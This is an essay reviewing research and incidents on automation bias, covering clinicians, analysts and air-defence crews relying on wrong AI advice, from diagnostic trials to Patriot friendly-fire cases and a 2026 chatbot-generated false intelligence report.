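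Better models therefore make the gains larger and the losses rarer, but they don't make the remaining errors easier to find. A consultant in 2023 could discover GPT-4's weaknesses in an afternoon. Someone whose model fails once in several hundred tasks has few failures to learn from, much like the Berlin trainees whose aid had worked perfectly until its first failure. Each new release can also change where the errors occur, as in the invoice example.

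### What people learn from an AI's mistakes

If the frontier of AI ability is jagged, people can learn where it lies only by seeing the AI succeed and fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied how this experience affects people's later use of a tool. Earlier studies had found that people judge an AI to be less accurate after it fails at an easy task. Anthis and colleagues expected that easy failures would also make people use it less.

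The 577 participants, all US adults, saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Depending on the participant, one, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw new diagrams and said how much they would pay for a chance to have the tool draw each one from their own description, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Under the payment rules, they did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

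Participants bid 27 cents on average after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. More errors clearly lowered the bids, but by less than they should have. If the tool succeeded as often as in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. People may have doubted their own ability to describe the diagrams, which would lower all the bids. If they expected this to spoil four in ten otherwise successful attempts, that would explain the 27 cents, but bids should then have dropped to 15 cents after five failures. On that assumption, bids fell only about half as much as the tool's record justified.

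Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Easy failures did lower people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, so they may have affected opinions more than behaviour. An exception was people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, who bid about 9 cents less after five easy failures than people who followed the subject more closely. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating, but it would make sense if people who have heard less about AI expect it to fail in the ways a person would.

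To explain the main result, Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends both on whether the AI's pattern of errors matches what people expected and on how clearly they can see the pattern. People accept that a calculator can do arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, because they know its limits. In this experiment, the failures depended on the complexity of the diagrams in both conditions, and the demonstration ran in order of difficulty, so both patterns were probably about equally easy to spot. The researchers suggest making the errors depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels, and expect this to reduce reliance more.

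The average bid, however, measures general willingness to use the tool and is a poor measure of whether people know where it fails. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid low for those and high for complex ones, but could have the same average bid as someone who had learned the opposite. Comparing each person's bids on simple and complex diagrams would better show whether people had learned where the tool fails.

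Older product-inspection experiments by Bansal and colleagues come closer to measuring that. The researchers varied the pattern of the AI's errors and found that people worked better with an AI whose errors consistently followed a simple rule. People did worse when the rule was complicated, when the AI failed only some of the time on the same kind of product, or when products had more features. People can therefore do better with a slightly less accurate AI if its errors are predictable. But participants played many rounds with immediate feedback, which few chatbot users receive.

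It is hard to learn when a language model will be wrong, because its errors can depend on the wording of a request, and the same request can produce a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. There is also little research on which error patterns people can learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) compares several patterns and notes that little earlier work had done so. Until there is more research, users probably do best to test a new model on a few problems from their own work whose answers they already know, and to repeat the test after each update.

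## Nurses and doctors given wrong AI advice

Hospitals that adopt AI tools usually rely on nurses and doctors to catch the tools' mistakes. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Unlike most of the people in the previous section's experiments, though, clinicians have years of professional training and can often check the advice against a scan, a chart or the patient.

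### Nurses using an early-warning tool

Early-warning software estimates which patients are about to need emergency care. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested how such a tool affected the judgement of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They describe the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Most of the students were undergraduates, who took part through a course activity, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

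Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. A display always showed the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. There were four versions of the task:

- no AI help
- a percentage prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations by the AI that highlighted the relevant data
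- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did well if they rated emergency patients high and the others low. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages compare the change in nurses' concern with how well the nurses distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. They are not shares of patients misjudged, so a loss can exceed 100%. Suppose that without AI, nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. On the most natural reading of the measure, a misleading prediction that lowers concern for an emergency patient by three points causes a loss of 100%, because nurses are then only as concerned as they would normally be about a non-emergency patient. A loss of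 120% would lower the rating to 3.4, while a gain of 60% would raise it to 8.8.

The annotations made little difference when nurses also saw a prediction. Shown alone, the annotations had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. Rayo told the university that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. This happened even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction, so the nurses had evidence against the wrong advice in front of them. Some of the Berlin trainees also followed a wrong diagnosis after checking every reading they needed.

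Nurses and the algorithm were good at different cases, and the algorithm struggled with some patients whom nurses judged easily without AI. But when nurses saw a misleading prediction for one of these patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Their strengths could have helped only if they had kept using their own judgement after seeing the prediction. Morey and his colleagues report that nurses did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right, but do not attribute this to laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the work to the AI.

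With ten cases per person, only a few patients can have been at either extreme, so the exact percentages depend heavily on who those patients were. The participants also judged patients from a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward could look at the patient directly and might notice that some predictions were wrong. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience would have helped.

### Testing good, mediocre and bad output

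Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method Joint Activity Testing, and their laboratory has used it since 2020. The testers choose challenging cases, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it does badly. People then work through the cases with and without the AI. The testers report the AI's effect on people at each level of its performance, instead of averaging over all the cases.

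An average improvement could hide much worse judgement for some patients. The midpoints of the nurse results are a gain of 60% with the best predictions and a loss of 108% with the worst. If a tool made only these two kinds of prediction and nine in ten were good, nurses would improve by 43% on average, and a hospital would probably be pleased with the tool. Yet for one patient in ten, the nurses' judgement would be worse than if they had ignored the chart and given every patient the same rating. The average would turn negative only if fewer than about 64% of the predictions were good.

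Because testers choose cases to cover both good and bad AI output, the tests show how people respond to a failure but not how often failures occur. A hospital would have to estimate the failure rate from its own patients, and again after any change that might affect the tool's accuracy.

AI Frontiers' essay, written by the people who developed this kind of testing, calls it the only reliable way to predict how people and AI will work together in practice. That is a strong claim, and other researchers get some of the same information by reporting results separately for right and wrong advice. The essay is more persuasive on what to do after a test exposes a failure. Developers will want to patch the fault, but no test finds every fault, and a patch can introduce new ones. The researchers therefore want evaluations to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. They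 also want a machine to show people any mismatch between it and the world, even when it has no internal sign of one. The dataset-shift scores described in the previous section are one attempt at this.

### How much experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a category of BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast-imaging findings, which helps doctors decide on the next step in care. They believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

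| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right. On the twelve mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for two or three on average, while the very experienced ones chose it for five or six, still fewer than half. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

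Wrong suggestions may have caused only part of that drop, because Dratsch and colleagues compared them with right suggestions, and radiologists working alone would also have made some mistakes. If the very experienced group would have rated 70% of those twelve mammograms correctly without any suggestion, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and the other 12 points of the drop came from the lack of right advice. The 45.5% figure is also rough, because that group had only five people.

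In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI annotations and once without. Some annotations were false alarms that marked harmless features of a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

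Experience seems to have protected readers fully from these false alarms but only partly from the wrong suggestions on mammograms, perhaps because the errors were of different kinds. A false alarm marks a particular spot, which a radiologist who knows the normal anatomy can check and dismiss. When the AI misses something, it marks no spot to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, so knowing what a cancer looks like would have been little help.

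Morey and his colleagues go further, saying that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The two imaging studies that compared levels of experience suggest that this is too pessimistic for specialists reading scans, though the groups were small. A hospital still couldn't rely on experience as a safeguard, since the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms on which the AI gave wrong advice.

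### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Clinical experience may protect only partly, and training in using AI might add to that protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

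The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

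The reviewers who scored the answers did not know which group each physician was in. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, physicians earned points for naming three possible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing up to three next steps. Someone with the wrong final diagnosis could therefore still score well for reasoning.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
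|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of the flawed advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group scored about 62% on the three with flawed advice, 23 points below the first group. The effect was presumably larger for physicians who read the flawed advice.

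Wrong advice still misled these physicians after 20 hours of AI training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 40 points on the flawed cases, or the same 23. An earlier trial with 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also enrolled only people with AI training.

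No group in the 2025 trial worked without AI. Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but a physician who spotted and ignored all three errors would still have missed the three good recommendations that the other group received. Some of the 23-point difference may therefore reflect the missing good advice rather than harm from the bad advice. This matters to a hospital deciding whether to introduce a chatbot, because it needs to know how its doctors would do without one.

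A better trial would randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong recommendations and some cases with no AI. That would show whether the course helped physicians tell right advice from wrong or only made them more sceptical. Results from short courses for students are not very encouraging so far. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI and then worked with a chatbot, but they did not reliably distinguish between its helpful and harmful influence.

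### Warnings from other AI models

The same group then tested whether warnings at the moment of decision would help (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, all the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half saw only the recommendations, and the other half also saw two cues.

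The first cue was the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, a reminder that it could be wrong. The second was a coloured light that rated the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry at ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to have three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

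Suppose the standard accuracy is 90% and the three models rate a recommendation at 100%, 95% and 60%. The average is 85%, so the one low rating turns the light red even though the other two are above 90%.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be very small or nearly twice this estimate. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. The average over all six cases isn't enough to tell whether it did, or whether orange lights led physicians to reject some good advice.

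The cues may not have made physicians better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it couldn't show which recommendations were wrong. It could have helped only indirectly, by making physicians more careful with all of them. The light varied from case to case, but it was based on three AI models' assessments. A physician who distrusted every recommendation with a red light would catch every error the light flagged without getting any better at judging recommendations.

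A second machine opinion therefore probably explains much of the improvement in scores, although the trial tested both cues together and can't separate their effects. A second opinion is useful because it supplies information that physicians may lack. But physicians may lose the benefit when the light is unavailable, and they may do worse than before if they come to depend on the light and it turns green for a wrong answer.

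Deliberate errors are also easier for the light to flag. The researchers inserted the flaws, so the rating models were checking mistakes they might never have made themselves. GPT-5.1 rated advice that came from its own family of models but had been altered. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, similar models are more likely to share it, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether the advice is wrong.

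Further trials could separate the explanations. One group could see only the accuracy figure and another only the light. The researchers could also calculate how well a physician would do by always obeying the light, then check whether real physicians do better. The most direct test of whether physicians can tell good advice from bad would be to remove the light after some practice and give them new cases.

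### When the errors are the AI's own

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors that an AI made on its own. They built CORA, a program that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then has a language model answer a question with links to its sources. In the study with physicians, which used Llama-4 Scout as the language model, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions.

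For each question, the physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The published counts also let readers separate the 736 decisions by whether CORA was right.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
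|---|---|---|
| Physicians correct before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% |
| Physicians correct afterwards | 90% | 34% |

Physicians answered each question alone and then again with CORA's advice. With the advice, their accuracy rose by 12 points overall but fell by 18 points on the questions CORA got wrong. Because this compares each physician's answers to the same questions, it isolates the harm from wrong advice, which the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues did not.

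CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so physicians with its help were still less accurate than the program alone. They lost more accuracy by keeping their own wrong answers than by following bad advice. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA was right, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an older trial, similarly found that access to a chatbot did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the chatbot scored higher alone. A course that only taught the physicians using CORA to be more sceptical could easily lower their accuracy.

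CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought at least one source supported its answer, compared with 66% of the others. But support from a source made wrong answers more convincing.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after an initial mistake | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

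Discernment, measured by d′ as in the first section, was about 0.3 when a source seemed to support CORA and about 1.0 when none did. Once physicians had decided that a source backed the answer, they were not much more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 48 cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. The study also did not vary the sources at random, and some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

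Still, the result is a reason for caution about the common advice to check an AI's sources. A source can support the AI's answer even when the answer is wrong for the patient, for example when an accurate textbook passage describes a disease the patient does not have.

### Planted errors and hospital practice

A fair criticism of these experiments is that the AI advice was wrong too often. Dratsch's radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the test mammograms, and Qazi's physicians received them for half of their cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

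The objection applies most strongly to the overall averages. At the mammography experiment's error rate, inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of the test cases and very experienced ones on 71%. If only one suggestion in twenty were wrong and radiologists responded to right and wrong suggestions as before, the figures would be 77% and 80%. Similarly, if the 2026 warnings helped only on flawed cases, a benefit of 7.6 points when half the cases were flawed would shrink to about 2 points at CORA's error rate of one in eight.

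The figures for wrong advice alone are harder to dismiss, because they describe what people do once an error has occurred, however rare errors are. People may respond worse to rarer errors, since many Berlin trainees missed the first failure of an aid that had always worked. Frequent planted errors may have made some physicians more wary. On the other hand, physicians could be less careful in experiments than at work, because a written case gives them no patient to examine and no colleague to ask, and nobody suffers if the answer is wrong.

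Evidence from hospitals is more encouraging, though it doesn't address how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports on a trial of CONCERN, an early-warning tool that draws on nurses' own signs of worry about a patient. Patients monitored by CONCERN were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care than patients with usual care, and the lead author, Sarah Rossetti, credits the combination of nurses' expertise and AI with saving lives. The tool's design may help because it passes on what nurses have noticed instead of giving them a competing judgment, but this may also make it less useful when nurses have missed a patient's decline.

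*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another real-world trial, checked whether doctors were copying an AI by comparing the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions doctors would have reached without it, in which case there would have been few errors to copy.

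In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, 76 of the 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI also reported positive results. AI can help on average and still do serious harm in the minority of cases where it is wrong, as the CORA study shows. A hospital could measure that harm by asking clinicians, in a sample of cases, to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, then comparing both with what happened to the patient.

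## Air-defence crews and intelligence analysts

Soldiers who operate an air-defence system can't see the aircraft or missile they are deciding about, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's advice can usually look at the patient. Much of the soldiers' evidence also comes from the same machine that advises them. Intelligence analysts have more sources and usually more time, but the people who act on their reports may not know how they reached their conclusions. Most of the evidence about these jobs comes from inquiries and news reports rather than experiments.

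### How Patriot selects its targets

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects objects, and its software classifies each one as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar). A separate system, called identification friend or foe, sends aircraft a radio query and listens for a coded reply.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air-defence system over more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

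Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded, and its software handled ambiguous objects poorly. When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for people to take part in every step. The Army then came to rely on automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

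Crews had very little time to respond to a missile during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. Crews had only part of that time, because the radar first had to detect and classify the missile. The general who later asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

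### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets in late March and early April 2003, killing three men, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The software had classified the first jet, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile.

Commanders then wanted to check each target again before firing. They left batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Some days later, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18.

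*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) had given a simpler account, in which the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for training because an operator might learn to spot a mislabelled aircraft, but in the later account the track did not come from an aircraft.

Hawley says the officer either did not know or did not remember what the order would do. This resembles the mode confusion that has led airline pilots into error. The standby step was meant as a safeguard, but because of it, the order to get ready made the system fire.

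### Trusting an alarm when most of the sky is friendly

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Two of the 11 engagements by US crews (18%) were against friendly jets.

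The board found that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot wrongly engaged aircraft on two of those sorties, or about one in 20,000. The same two errors would have been 0.2% of its engagements if the enemy had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, but 100% if the enemy had fired none. Patriot could be equally good at telling missiles from aircraft in all three cases, but its alarms would be much more reliable in a war with many enemy missiles.

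The type of alarm mattered too. US crews fired at ten supposed ballistic missiles, nine of which were real. The one supposed anti-radiation missile they fired at was the Tornado. A single case can't establish an error rate, but it shows why a single level of trust in the whole system is too crude.

The stakes also favoured firing. The MIT slides estimate that failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, and shooting down a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. Suppose a missed missile would kill 1,000 people, a mistaken shot would kill two, and an interceptor always hits. Firing then minimises expected deaths whenever the chance that the target is a real missile exceeds 2 in 1,002, or about 0.2%. On those assumptions, a crew whose only evidence is a ballistic-missile alarm should fire. The argument is much weaker for the Tornado, because an anti-radiation missile threatens a radar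 and its crew rather than a city.

Crews therefore needed better information to deal with false ballistic-missile alarms, since more doubt alone would have been a poor remedy. The Defense Science Board found that they lacked this information. The friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and air-defence systems shared too little data, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The board's public summary doesn't give the number of false alarms that crews caught, so readers can't calculate from it what share of the system's errors crews rejected.

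### What the Army taught its crews

The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. In passages Hawley quotes, it called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, and they qualified by performing the routines correctly. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, and after 1991 it had reduced its crews' experience and the amount of training they received.

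Tests before the war had revealed the classification errors, but operator training did not cover them. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. The board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who did not abort the missile that hit the F/A-18. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had taught them. He had warned about such accidents in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the investigating team later told him he had predicted everything that happened.

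Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that a 2003 Army briefing urged crews to operate Patriot manually. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control and to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such training resembles the varied practice in Landman's experiment.

The Army changed its training, which now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches trainees to question the system's classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient, and crews still made similar errors in tests when events did not go as expected. Hawley bases his conclusions on long observation, not on a comparison of crews trained in different ways. He also doubts that training can fully overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

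The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, reacted to the second shooting by withdrawing the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews then needed specific permission for each shot, and Hawley says getting it often takes too long against a ballistic missile. This extreme scepticism did no harm in 2003 only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents back to how the military buys and develops software. Hawley similarly says of Patriot that the Army does most of its serious testing with users when the design is nearly finished and changes are hard to make. Air-defence crews still mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after identifying it as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting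 Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. The report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* broke the story). Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the sequence of events that CNN's sources described:

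1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
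5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo.

Accounts differ on how many sources described the fourth step. Ynet cites four sources for both the boarding preparations and the aircraft. *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, reports that four sources described the plan to intercept the ship, several mentioned boarding, and another mentioned aircraft in the air. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source and is a judgement about what China might have done.

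CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official said the two are not very different. Keating (2026) adds in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the public does not know exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

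The analyst had the intelligence on the cargo list and could have caught the error first by comparing it with the chatbot's answer. Using AI a second time made the error harder for others to catch. Military officials are used to trusting reports in the standard format, and this one apparently did not make clear that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Readers had little reason to treat it differently from a report based on an analyst's own reading of the evidence.

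More readers would not necessarily have helped. Three people who each independently catch half of all errors will together miss one in eight, but if all three see only the same polished report, they are likely to miss the same errors, and the share missed could be far higher.

The check that worked was tracing the claim back to its source. It prevented the operation, but only at a late stage. Nobody has said publicly what prompted the check, so it could have been a routine step or the result of a lucky suspicion. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. One source said the chatbot's error was not an isolated case.

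Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the evidence. The ship report fits that description, although a careless analyst could have made the same mistake without a chatbot.

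### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, while later accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry mention about 120 children. The inquiry's report was still unpublished in mid-October, and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed news that it would not be published before the 3 November elections were over. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

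The best-supported finding is that the targeting data were out of date. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the tool the analyst used was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database.

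The role of AI in the Minab school strike in Iran is disputed. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and proposes targets, and Anthropic's Claude model helped rank them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials blamed people, pointing to old data that people had maintained. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had relied heavily on Maven and expected it to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

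These accounts can all be true. People could have left the wrong entry in the database, and others could have failed to check it because they thought Maven would. Their failure to check would be complacency about a function Maven did not have. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that nothing in the reporting establishes that AI independently chose to attack a school. It is unclear whether commanders used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. After staff cuts, nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site.

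Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The feature does some of the checking that staff had wrongly assumed Maven was doing, but it too will miss a note like the one from 2019 if the note is in a system it isn't connected to. Staff who rely on the feature may also check less carefully themselves.

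### Do people who know more about AI trust it less?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national-security setting, with help from either a human or an AI. The researchers told some participants that the helper was highly competent and others that it was less competent. They also measured participants' existing knowledge of AI and experience with it.

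People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to using its advice. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. Reliance on the advice also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the helper was said to be.

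If training moves people along this curve, a short introduction to AI could make beginners rely on it too much. The consultants who did worst on the brand task had also received a short introduction to GPT-4. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways that explain their caution. Their lower reliance may also reflect scepticism rather than an ability to tell when the AI is wrong. The participants were members of the public, not trained analysts.

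Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts, who are used to AI tools, may be more inclined to trust them without enough scrutiny. This could still fit with the idea that experience of AI protects people, because using a chatbot every day is different from understanding how it fails. A young analyst with plenty of practice and little technical knowledge could be at the point on the curve where automation bias is common. However, the officials were only giving an impression of their younger colleagues, and Horowitz and Kahn's main result concerns knowledge of AI rather than age or years in intelligence work.

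Older analysts may also be at risk. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The article also quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. If that happens, analysts would lose some of their advantage over the machine in the rare cases where they need it.

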